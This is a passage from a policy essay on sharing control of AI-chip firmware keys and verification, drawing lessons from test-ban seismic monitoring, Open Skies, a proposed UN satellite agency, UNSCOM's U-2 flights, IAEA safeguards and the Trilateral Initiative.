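An international body might work faster and give smaller states a voice. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, suggest that a quorum of representatives to a body like the IAEA could approve updates. These representatives might not be independent, since Aarne and Petrie expect that even if a state split its votes among several people, it would press them to vote together. A central office could also be vulnerable. A Sandia review, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and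 recommendations* (1996), identified the data centre of the planned nuclear test-ban network as a potential single point of failure. A chip body could reduce this risk by keeping its key shares in several countries.

Each state could instead use a separate key to certify the chips it had inspected. Spain might certify chip 4711 without waiting for China, and China could decide for itself whether to trust that certification. Separate keys work for statements about chips, because two states can publish different findings, but not for firmware that enforces a common rule. If any one of five states could approve an update, each could install whatever version suited it.

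A mixed arrangement would therefore make more sense than giving every key to one custodian. States could certify chips separately and approve firmware jointly. An international body could maintain the registry, with several states signing each new edition so that the body could not secretly give different states different lists.

It is unclear whether any government has formally proposed joint custody of chip keys. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the flexHEG reports, but this does not commit Britain to sharing keys. Ammann works at the agency but wrote the 2025 article in an independent capacity.

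### What shared keys cannot fix

A chipmaker could hand over the official firmware key and still keep hidden access if it had copied the device keys at the factory or left a second firmware key in the chip's permanent code. To guard against this, each device could generate its own key during supervised assembly, and inspectors could examine the permanent code in a sample of chips. These safeguards would have to accompany the transfer of the official key.

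If a chip already in use has Nvidia's public key permanently built into its circuits, it will continue to accept firmware that Nvidia signs. If the key is replaceable, Nvidia could sign one last update that installs the states' keys instead. The states would then need proof that the update had reached every chip and that nobody could reverse it.

Refusing to renew firmware is dangerous even without a lockdown. If a state with a veto discovers a flaw that lets it escape the rules on its own chips, it can block the repair and keep an advantage over states whose chips are still restricted. Aarne and Petrie think even this possibility could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states. A lower approval threshold for security repairs might help, but the states would have to ensure that nobody disguised a new restriction as a repair.

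A state's refusal to approve a firmware update does less harm if the system only verifies. If the firmware expired, other states could stop accepting the chips' reports while the chips continued to run. The states could then rely on inspections and other evidence until they agreed on an update.

Shared keys also do little to reassure a state that distrusts the hardware. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), by engineers from Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, starts from the need for both parties to trust the measurements. Five signatures on an update prove only that five states approved the code. To establish that a chip is running it, the states would still have to check the chip's design and production.

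## How did national earthquake monitoring become a shared test-ban system?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and its members watch for them with a network that no single government controls. That network grew out of national ones that the United States and the Soviet Union built, partly in secret, to detect each other's tests. The change took nearly forty years, and most of the technical work came before the treaty.

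### Secret networks and failed talks

Underground nuclear explosions, like earthquakes, send out seismic waves that sensitive instruments can record thousands of kilometres away. The Soviet Union built observatories in Kazakhstan, including one at Makanchi, specifically to watch for nuclear tests around the world, according to the Institute of Geophysical Research's *Observation network*. In 1960 the United States began a network of standard seismographs, many of which it gave to other countries. It presented the network as basic science and did not tell the host countries its full surveillance purpose, according to *Seismograph diplomacy*.

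Experts from the Eastern and Western blocs met in Geneva in July 1958 to discuss how to monitor a test ban. They had seismic data from only one fully contained underground test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT). According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts, while two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land, which were expected to identify 90% of explosions of five kilotons or more.

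The experts already doubted whether they could trust stations run by the country under suspicion. Their only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion should push the ground up at every distant station, while an earthquake should pull it down at some. Western experts pointed out that a host could make an explosion look like an earthquake by swapping a few wires.

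The deadlock was over on-site inspections. Seismic monitoring would leave some events unidentified, and Western governments wanted technical criteria to trigger an inspection automatically. The Soviet government feared espionage and wanted each case decided by a commission in which every member had a veto. In 1959 an American seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales put the real number at about zero, but nobody knew that until the early 1970s.

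In 1960 the United States proposed a quota that came to about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. By early 1963 it was asking for seven, according to the records of the Geneva disarmament committee, the ENDC. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered two or three. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* records his negotiator saying that the offer was not an opening bid, because Moscow opposed even one inspection in principle. That summer the two countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left underground tests legal.

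### Twenty years of joint trials

For the next decade each side relied on national technical means, the monitoring assets that a state owns and runs itself. In 1973, after another meeting of experts, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a system. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025).

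The group included scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, India and Pakistan, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986. Its job was to specify a network of stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data. The scientists did not have to agree on a treaty or on whether anyone had broken one.

They divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal, including its arrival time and strength, which every station would report routinely. Level II was the full recording, which a station would send only when another country asked about a particular event. A country could therefore join by sending a few numbers a day. The early exchanges went by telex.

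| Trial | What countries exchanged | Where experts processed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Level I summaries, mostly over the links that weather services used | Experimental international centres |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings, about 3.1 megabytes a day | Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area |
| 1995–2000 | A continuous flow of recordings, later joined by other kinds of data | One prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia |

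Most of the signals came from natural earthquakes, so countries could practise without revealing anything about their weapons. In 1991 a Soviet and an American centre worked on data from the same network, and neither government had to accept the other's analysis. More than 50 countries took part in the last trial, and visiting scientists from many of them worked in Arlington. The prototype centre's bulletins listed 99,212 events. The transfer of its software to the treaty organisation in Vienna was completed in early 2002.

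Console was a member of the group and naturally thinks well of it. But the scientists' cooperation is striking, because their predecessors in the late 1950s had split along national lines over instruments, theories and data (Barth, 1998, *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations*).

### American instruments near the Soviet test site

In May 1986 a private American environmental organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put one superpower's instruments near the other's test site, which had not happened in the group's trials. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and by the end of August joint teams had set up three stations about 200 km from the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. The NRDC's Thomas Cochran describes the project in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification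 Project* (1987).

The equipment needed an American export licence. Officials neither endorsed nor opposed the project but granted the licence in record time, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). An earlier plan had failed because of export controls. In 1979 the United States offered to put a seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk, and Moscow accepted a few months later. By then Washington had tightened its technology controls in response to the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it decided it could not supply the equipment, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). A trial of chip verification could fail in the same way if export rules kept the test equipment from the other side.

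The Soviet Union had suspended its own tests when the stations opened. Before it resumed them in February 1987, it ordered the Americans to switch off their instruments, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests* reported. A military official flew to each station a few days before a test and sealed the equipment, and the team could not restart it until another official came. Over the first few tests, the stations were shut down about half the time.

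Cochran argued that the shutdowns did little damage, because the stations were meant to show that monitors could catch unannounced tests, and the shutdowns gave the NRDC advance notice of announced ones. That argument is reasonable for a demonstration, but under a real ban, a host that could seal the instruments could do so before a secret test. Any unexplained shutdown would therefore have to count as a warning.

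The United States was supposed to have three matching stations around its Nevada test site. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes similar equipment in both countries and a data link between the two networks. But the Reagan administration limited Soviet seismologists to seven-day visits unless they first watched a demonstration of the administration's preferred way of measuring explosions. The seismologists never saw the proposed sites and had to choose them from slides, maps and rock samples while in California.

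The private project gradually became an official one. In April 1988, a programme with US government funding took over the American side, and the stations moved to new sites, including Obninsk and Arti. When the two governments later wrote verification rules for another treaty, they named Obninsk, Arti and Novosibirsk as stations where the United States could measure Soviet tests. Cochran (1990) gives these details in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*.

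### Measuring the same explosion

That other treaty was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from outside the country, and the United States got its estimates wrong.

Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the cooler rock under the Kazakh site carries them well. Richards and Zavales give formulas, published in 1981 and 1992, that relate an explosion's magnitude *m* to its yield *Y* in kilotons:

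Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08, which the Nevada formula would convert to about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. American analysts knew they needed a correction, but in 1977 a review panel chose one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 until 1990, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The treaty provided for an exchange of test data that would have helped correct the error, but only after ratification, which the United States put off.

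In December 1987 the two governments agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would measure an explosion at the other's test site. Washington favoured a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The method requires advance notice and access to the site, so it cannot detect a secret test. For an explosion near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons.

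The teams measured an American explosion on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one on 14 September. The White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Yet at the American test CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismographs gave 140. Van der Vink and Paine emphasise this irony, but Paine worked for the NRDC, which favoured seismic monitoring, and one explosion cannot show which method is generally better. Outsiders could not check the results because Washington kept the data classified, although Moscow did not object to their release.

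The experiment still led to an agreement. The new rules allowed both methods and gave them equal weight, and the threshold treaty entered into force in 1990, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

Stations inside the country also made seismic estimates more accurate, because they could record types of waves that fade over long distances. If one method is accurate to within a factor *K*, then *Z* independent methods of equal quality are together accurate to within

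*F* = *K*^(1/√*Z*).

If a method of estimating yield is uncertain by a factor of two, 95% of its estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining three such methods narrows the range to between 100 and 225 kilotons.

Accounts differ on how much this work helped bring about a complete test ban. The Russian researchers Amramina and Pilipenko credit the joint stations with restarting stalled official talks. Van der Vink and Paine think verification was never the main obstacle, and that several American administrations wanted to keep testing new weapons. The timing supports their view, since Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s, almost thirty years before the treaty, monitoring had reached the standard Washington demanded in 1963. The trials could not make governments want a ban, but they gave diplomats a tested design for the seismic network when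 formal negotiations began in 1994. The diplomats finished the treaty in under three years.

### Who controls each part

When complete, the treaty's International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. (The CTBTO is the treaty's organisation in Vienna, which still works through a preparatory commission.)

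| Type | Planned number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Sends recordings of ground movement to Vienna continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Records continuously and sends data when Vienna asks |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Listens for explosions in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Detects very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Collects radioactive particles, and at some stations gases |
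| Laboratory | 16 | Analyses samples from the radionuclide stations |

The division between primary and auxiliary stations resembles the one between Level I and Level II. The few primary stations report continuously, and the auxiliary stations add detail about events that merit closer study.

Makanchi, the former Soviet observatory, shows how states divide control. It passed to a Kazakh institute in 1994 and is now one of the primary stations. The institute runs it, but the CTBTO must certify that its equipment meets a common specification. The station signs its data, and its enclosures have tamper detectors, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System*.

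The data centre in Vienna combines Makanchi's recordings with those of other stations to work out where and when each event happened. The CTBTO offers every signatory the raw data and the analysis, and leaves each to decide whether someone has tested a bomb, according to *The power of verification* (2025). A Chinese seismologist who distrusts the centre's conclusion can repeat the calculation.

A state that suspects a violation can ask for an explanation and, once the treaty is in force, for an on-site inspection. The treaty's Executive Council will have 51 members from different regions (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026), and an inspection will need 30 votes. This compromise settled the argument of 1958, because technical criteria do not trigger an inspection automatically but no single state can veto one.

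### National monitoring alongside the shared network

States did not have to give up their own monitoring. The treaty lets them use information from national technical means, including to support a request for an inspection, if they obtain it in line with international law. It also forbids other states from interfering with those means. The US Air Force still runs its own detection network.

This made the shared system easier for the major powers to accept, because none of them had to depend on the CTBTO for its security. A government that can compare the CTBTO's data with its own would probably notice tampering. Smaller states gain more, since without the CTBTO most of them would have to take a major power's word for what had happened, as they did during the dispute over Soviet yields.

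### The record so far

The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The first, in October 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1, and more than 20 of the system's seismic stations recorded it although the network was far from complete. The sixth, in September 2017, was much larger, at about 6.1.

Detecting an explosion is easier than measuring it. The Kazakh formula gives a yield of about 0.3 kilotons for North Korea's 2006 test, while the Nevada formula gives 1.7, and nobody has calibrated the test site with an explosion of known size. Seismic waves also cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, so monitors look for radioactive gas. A station in Canada detected some about two weeks after the 2006 test, but the network found none after the second test, in 2009.

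By November 2025 the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. Progress has slowed sharply, with 300 facilities certified between 2000 and 2019 and only seven in the next six years. The conference paper *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* describes the remaining sites as the hardest, logistically and politically. CTBTO (2026) reports that maintaining existing facilities has also become a central concern.

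The treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States and China have signed but never ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, though it remains a signatory and said it would keep its stations running.

Lassina Zerbo, a former head of the CTBTO, told EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* that the organisation operates the network "as if we were into force". States can therefore share monitoring for decades before a treaty becomes binding, but until then they have no legal right under it to inspect the site of a suspicious explosion.

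### Could AI chips follow the same path?

Engineers from rival countries could run long joint trials in which they time the replies of ordinary commercial chips, much as the seismologists practised on earthquakes. They could start by exchanging brief results, such as whether a chip had answered from within an agreed region, and ask for the full timings only when two results conflicted. But they would have less time than the seismologists, who worked for twenty years on instruments that changed slowly, because Nvidia brings out a new generation of AI chips every year or two. A trial would have to concentrate on message formats and procedures that would outlast any one chip.

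Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. Earthquake recordings reveal few military secrets, and scientists want them for research and tsunami warnings. Even so, the Soviet Union sealed the stations during its tests, and the United States classified the results of the joint experiment. The locations and numbers of AI chips are always sensitive, for companies as well as armies.

Chip owners could limit the damage by reporting only a region or a total. But other states could then no longer repeat the analysis from raw data, as a Chinese or Kazakh seismologist can to challenge Vienna's findings. American overestimates of Soviet tests persisted partly because few outsiders had the figures needed to correct them. Similar mistakes could persist in a chip system that published only conclusions.

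The Soviet Union accepted foreign instruments partly because the 1986 agreement imposed equal duties, promising stations around both countries' test sites. Equal duties did not require the same number of stations in each country. In 1960 the United States proposed 21 posts on Soviet territory and 11 on its own, and the Soviet Union countered with 15 and 11. A chip agreement could likewise apply one rule to countries with very different numbers of chips. The Chip Security Act does not do this, because it exempts chips inside the United States.

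Seismic monitoring also has a physical advantage that chip verification lacks, because seismic waves cross borders whether or not a government cooperates. If Russia disconnected its stations, instruments in Norway and Kazakhstan would still record a sizeable Russian test. Landmark servers, however, would receive no more data from AI chips that a state disconnected from them. The United States and the Soviet Union could monitor each other's tests for decades before they shared any data, so neither had to rely on the other's cooperation to detect tests while they negotiated the rules. Rivals verifying AI chips would need each other's cooperation much sooner.

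## Where else have states tried to share monitoring, and what happened?

The major powers accepted a shared seismic network partly because each could still monitor the others without their help. Governments have also tried to share aircraft, satellites, nuclear inspections and plutonium detectors. Two of the five attempts below never got past planning and trials, and only one became a system that most of the world's states still use.

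### Open Skies: from refusal to treaty to withdrawal

In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's countries. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, promised to consider the idea, but Nikita Khrushchev, who held the real power, called it a "bald espionage plot" (Dorn 1987, *Peacekeeping Satellites*). Khrushchev said the West wanted to locate Soviet rocket troops and other vital targets before choosing a moment to attack.

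The offer set the same terms for both sides, since each would have opened its territory, but the Soviet Union had more to lose because it kept much more of its military activity secret. A rule that every state must declare where its AI chips are could also affect states unequally if some already publish a lot about their data centres and others publish almost nothing.

Soviet objections to satellite photography faded once the Soviet Union could take such pictures itself. In the early 1960s, Soviet diplomats campaigned at the United Nations against American reconnaissance satellites, which they considered illegal. In July 1963, Khrushchev offered to show satellite photographs to the Belgian foreign minister, and by September the Soviet delegate had dropped the usual complaints. The two countries' arms treaties of the 1970s then protected satellites from interference.

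President George H. W. Bush revived the aircraft proposal in 1989. NATO countries and former members of the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992, and it entered into force ten years later. Its preamble calls for observation "on the basis of equity and effectiveness".

Under the Treaty on Open Skies, individual states owned the aircraft, but members agreed on what the planes could carry. The treaty requires unarmed planes with "agreed sensors" (treaty text, Government of Canada). Members jointly certified each aircraft and its sensors, and the observed state could insist on supplying the plane under the "taxi" option (GKToday, *Treaty on Open Skies*).

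If Russia wanted to fly over Germany under the Open Skies Treaty, German experts could first inspect the plane to confirm that its cameras were no sharper than the treaty allowed, and German monitors would then join the flight. Both countries would receive the pictures, and Poland could buy a copy, because any member could obtain data from any flight (Congressional Research Service, 2016). A small country could therefore see far more than its own annual quota of flights would show.

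Any change to the equipment needed unanimous approval, so a member that wanted a new camera had to demonstrate it to the others. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the camera also had to be commercially available to all members. When Russia asked in 2016 to use digital sensors on one of its aircraft, critics objected that Russia would gather better intelligence than other members could. The veto protected members from a rival's technical advantage, but it could also leave them all with outdated cameras.

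Disputes over access to territory lasted longer. The Treaty on Open Skies let members restrict flights only for safety, not for national security, according to an encyclopedia entry. The US State Department complained that Russia nevertheless refused flights over Chechnya and nearby areas, and limited them over Moscow and along part of its border with Georgia.

After years of such complaints, the United States left the treaty in November 2020. Russia announced in January 2021 that it would follow. In May the Biden administration told Moscow that it would not rejoin, and Russia left that December.

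The American exit made the treaty less favorable to Russia, because America's allies could still fly over Russian territory but Russia could no longer fly over the United States. Both governments also had reconnaissance satellites, so they lost less by leaving than a member without satellites would have. The treaty remained in force after they left, but it no longer covered the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals.

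### A satellite agency that the superpowers did not want

In May 1978 France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency to check arms agreements and watch for crises. At the time only the United States and the Soviet Union could do this from space. The French Government noted in its memorandum (1978) that military satellites were already very precise. France wanted to put such observation "at the service of the international community" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency*, 1983).

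The UN General Assembly voted 121 to 0 that year to study the idea. The 18 abstentions came from the Soviet bloc and the United States.

The United Nations' *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979) collects the views that governments then sent in. Austria complained that only the states that owned nuclear weapons could check on one another, even though the weapons threatened every state. It wanted the agency to have its own analysis centre, staffed by experts who took no political instructions. Austria also thought a second source of information might stop a major power that had misread its own data from starting a nuclear war. Canada liked the agency's purpose but doubted that the most advanced states would reveal everything they could do.

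The United States replied that the agency was "neither feasible nor desirable". In Dorn's summary, it argued that members would struggle to agree on how to make decisions and who could see the data, that analysts often need information from many other sources to interpret a satellite picture, and that the system would cost too much. It also argued that verification should suit a particular agreement, and that the parties to that agreement were best placed to carry it out.

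Moscow objected mainly that the agency would monitor states without any link to actual disarmament. It also questioned the agency's legal status. Cuba, a Soviet ally, warned of interference in states' internal affairs. France answered that the parties to each disarmament agreement could decide how the agency would help them, or the UN Security Council could call on it. The Soviet Union still moved from abstaining to voting against the proposal in 1982. The resolution passed by 126 votes to 9, with 11 abstentions, including the United States.

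Some of the American arguments had merit. An agency with only photographs could mistake a warehouse for a missile factory, but one that relied on Washington and Moscow for other intelligence would lose much of its independence. The Netherlands, at first sympathetic, later doubted that all states would accept "intrusive and indiscriminate" collection of information. Dorn, who argued for the agency, puts more weight on the superpowers' resistance. Both explanations fit the record, since an agency would have ended the superpowers' monopoly whatever its practical faults.

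The proposal's supporters disagreed about how far the agency should depend on national equipment. Romania suggested that the most heavily armed states lend the agency satellites free of charge at first. Spain wanted the agency eventually to launch its own satellites and interpret the pictures itself. The General Assembly last formally considered the proposal in 1983, and governments never created the agency. Hashimoto (1994), in *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, suggested reviving the proposal with civilian as well as military satellites.

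American companies control the keys to AI chips, which gives Washington a comparable advantage today. The history of the satellite agency suggests that other states' demands alone may not persuade Washington to share that control. But checking a chip, unlike taking a satellite photograph, requires the owner's cooperation, and the United States would gain that cooperation by sharing control.

### American spy planes under a UN flag

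After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission called UNSCOM to find and dismantle Iraq's banned weapons. The commission had no reconnaissance aircraft, so the United States lent it a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. The U-2 flew for the UN, but its pilot and cameras were American.

Iraq objected from the start, protesting in August 1991 that the choice of an American U-2 and pilot raised doubts about whether the commission was a cover for other purposes. By Iraq's account, the commission's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, had said that combat planes would escort the U-2 if Iraq refused the flights.

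The dispute nearly led to fighting in November 1997, when Iraq threatened to shoot at the plane and the United States threatened to retaliate. The U-2 flew over Iraq for about four hours without drawing fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and Iraq Air Their Mutual Hostility at the United Nations*. That day, Iraq's foreign minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General that his government no longer regarded the U-2 as a UN inspection tool.

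In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, so the reports did not cause the inspections to end. But they supported an accusation Iraq had made for years and made it harder to send the same commission back. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of people on loan from their governments.

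Iraq still objected to the plane after the staff changed. In January 2003 Amer al-Saadi, an Iraqi presidential adviser, said that an aircraft with an American crew was "still a spy plane" even under a UN mandate, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He added that flights lasting up to six hours would cause problems for Iraq's air defences. Iraq approved the flights on 10 February, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Approves Use of Surveillance Planes to Aid Inspectors* (2003).

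The U-2 that flew later that month carried UN markings and followed the inspectors' instructions, according to UN News' *UN inspectors carry out first U-2 surveillance flights in Iraq* (2003). The inspectors also hoped to add a French Mirage, a Russian Antonov and some drones. With aircraft from several countries, they could have compared one state's pictures with another's, much as paired processors from rival blocs would check each other inside a chip. The American-led invasion in March ended the inspections before anyone could tell whether this arrangement worked.

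Iraq was biased, because it had hidden weapons programmes from inspectors and would have disliked any effective surveillance. But the United States, which was openly hostile to Iraq's government, operated the cameras, and UN markings could not show that the pictures were used only for UN purposes. An international chip agency that borrowed Nvidia's landmark servers would face a similar difficulty, because whoever could already copy the data could still do so under the agency's direction.

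### How the IAEA took over American inspections

In the 1950s the United States sold nuclear reactors and fuel under bilateral agreements that let American officials check that the buyer was not using them for weapons. The United States wanted the IAEA to take over these checks, called safeguards, but many buyers had misgivings about the IAEA's system. From 1961 to 1963 the Kennedy administration debated whether to force buyers to accept the change or persuade them to, and it generally preferred persuasion.

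Japan's agreement of September 1963 shows how the handover worked. Japan, the United States and the Agency kept an inventory of the equipment and material that the Agency was to inspect, and Japan and the United States jointly notified the Agency of new transfers. The United States agreed to suspend its own rights over any item while it was on the inventory, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (1963). If a reactor came off the inventory, the suspension ended, so the United States did not have to give up its rights permanently.

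Other agreements followed. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard in the mid-1960s that the United States and six other countries had amended their agreements within a single year to permit the transfer. Britain and Japan also asked the Agency to administer their bilateral safeguards, according to "The World and Japan" Database (1967).

Some American officials wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect nuclear exports to Western Europe. Others preferred to leave the job to Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, to strengthen European unity, and they won the argument in 1958 (Fischer, 2007, *Nuclear Safeguards*).

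By the time states opened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for signature in 1968, the Agency had staff, procedures and several years of experience. The treaty made the Agency the inspector for members without nuclear weapons, which few people had expected when the transfers began. The arrangement has lasted for more than half a century.

The original handover did not cover American facilities, which made it easier. The Agency took over checks on what the United States had sold, and the buyers were mostly friendly countries that already accepted inspection. The United States later offered some of its own civilian plants for inspection, but kept the right to withdraw them if they became relevant to national security. A similar transfer for AI chips could let an international body check exported chips without giving it access to chips in the United States.

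### A plutonium detector that both sides could trust

In 1996 Russia, the United States and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the IAEA could inspect plutonium and highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons. Each country would choose what material to submit but could not take it back (Shea 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). The ban on withdrawal would have corrected a weakness of the voluntary arrangements. In 1993, for example, the United States had put two tonnes of plutonium and ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium under inspection, but it could have withdrawn them at any time.

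The main obstacle was secrecy. Inspectors normally measure nuclear material in detail, but the three parties concluded that every available method could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They agreed to put the instruments behind an "information barrier", which hides the measurements and shows only whether the material passed an agreed test.

A Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built such a device, called the AVNG. Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, in *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, describe its three tests:

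- whether a sealed container holds plutonium
- whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, which indicates weapons-grade material
- whether the plutonium weighs more than 2 kilograms

Each answer appears as a green or red light. Inspectors would see three green lights whether the container held 3 kilograms of plutonium with a ratio of 0.06 or 4 kilograms with a ratio of 0.05, so they could not work out the design of the weapon.

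#### How could an inspector know that the lights were honest?

The country under inspection would build the device and certify that it leaked no secrets, so that country could also rig the lights to turn green every time. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, said the Agency's most challenging task was authentication, which meant proving that the equipment gave true results.

The working group considered letting the Agency build the device, but the host's security review might have taken 18 months. The group preferred to have the host make several copies. The Agency would take some away to examine and seal the rest.

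Suppose the host makes ten devices, and the Agency picks five at random to take apart and one of the other five to use. If the host has rigged one device, the chance that the Agency uses it is 1 in 10. Rigging two makes it more likely that the inspectors will find at least one, and the host's chance of getting away with it falls to about 9%:

(8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6) × 2/5 ≈ 0.09.

In this example the host can never do better than 10%. But the calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a rigged device when they take it apart, which may be difficult if someone has hidden the change inside a processor.

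The AVNG also had an "open" mode that displayed its full measurements of non-secret plutonium, which inspectors could compare with the material's known properties. To prevent the device from measuring accurately only in this mode, its designers used two computers. One made the measurements and received no information about which mode was in use, and the other controlled the display. Data could pass only from the first computer to the second. The device had no permanent storage for measurements and erased its working memory after each session.

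#### Three days in Sarov

Russia demonstrated the AVNG to American observers in June 2009. The device was in a secure area that the Americans could not enter, so they followed the work by telephone from a conference room. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues write in *AVNG Authentication Features* that the observers watched a video of the morning's tests each afternoon.

The Americans needed to know that the video was genuine. Each morning they gave the Russians an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera. Once they chose which plutonium sample the Russians would measure next, and another time they asked for an empty container in place of one with radioactive sources. The results in the video matched their choices. These requests served much the same purpose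 as the random number in a location check.

American scientists had built a similar device and shown it to a Russian delegation. The delegation chose a sample for a second measurement and saw the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*.

Thron and colleagues describe several layers of evidence from the checks in Sarov, including joint design meetings, documents, seals and random choices, but they do not claim that these gave complete certainty. Their group included people who had worked on the project, and the test used reference samples instead of parts from a weapon. The observers had no reason to expect Russia to cheat during a demonstration. The demonstration was therefore a good test of the procedure but a weak test of whether it could resist fraud.

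#### Why the three parties stopped

Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* reports that Russia and the United States were close to a model agreement by November 2001. The parties had largely settled how inspection would begin at one storage site in each country. In 2002 their experts reported finding "no technical problem" that would prevent the Agency from doing the job.

That verdict was too favorable, because the experts had not fully settled how to authenticate the equipment or what would happen if a container failed a test. They did have a working rule that cheating mattered if it removed about 1% of the monitored stock, which is ten containers in a store of 1,000. Inspectors would need to check about 260 containers at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten gaps.

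Political support disappeared before the parties could settle the remaining issues. The Americans wanted to submit whole plutonium weapon cores, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first, so the two sides could not easily offer matching material. A separate plutonium agreement in 2000 drew attention away from the project. The Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors, and in 2002 they chose, in Shea's words, to "call it a success, and walk away". The initiative never brought any weapon material under inspection, and the demonstration in Sarov took place seven years after it ended.

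### How the five cases compare

| Case | Who owned the equipment? | Who saw the data? | Were the duties equal? | How long did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies | Member states, which inspected one another's aircraft and sensors | Both states involved in a flight, and any other member that bought copies | Yes in form, since every member opened its whole territory | Flights under the treaty began in 2002. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
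| Satellite agency | National governments at first and later the agency, under some proposals | Governments never agreed | All states would have been open to observation | It never began |
| U-2 flights over Iraq | The United States | UN inspectors and the American operators | No, only Iraq was under inspection | 1991 to 1998, and about a month in 2003 |
| Transfer of American safeguards | Buyers owned the reactors, and the IAEA ran the inspections | The IAEA | No, the checks covered American exports and not American facilities | It led into the NPT system, which still operates |
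| Trilateral Initiative | The host would have built the detector, and the IAEA would have authenticated it | The inspector would have seen only pass or fail | Broadly, although the two countries disagreed about what to submit | Six years of joint work, with no inspections of weapon material |

Five cases are enough to disprove some simple rules. Reciprocity does not guarantee that an arrangement will last, since equal duties did not keep the United States and Russia in Open Skies. Nor is it always necessary, since the unequal transfer of safeguards lasted. It may still be necessary between rivals, because the countries that accepted the unequal transfer were mostly America's friends or customers, and Iraq accepted inspection after losing a war, while China is in neither position. The Trilateral Initiative shows that governments may not adopt a verification system even after engineers have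 solved most of the technical problems.

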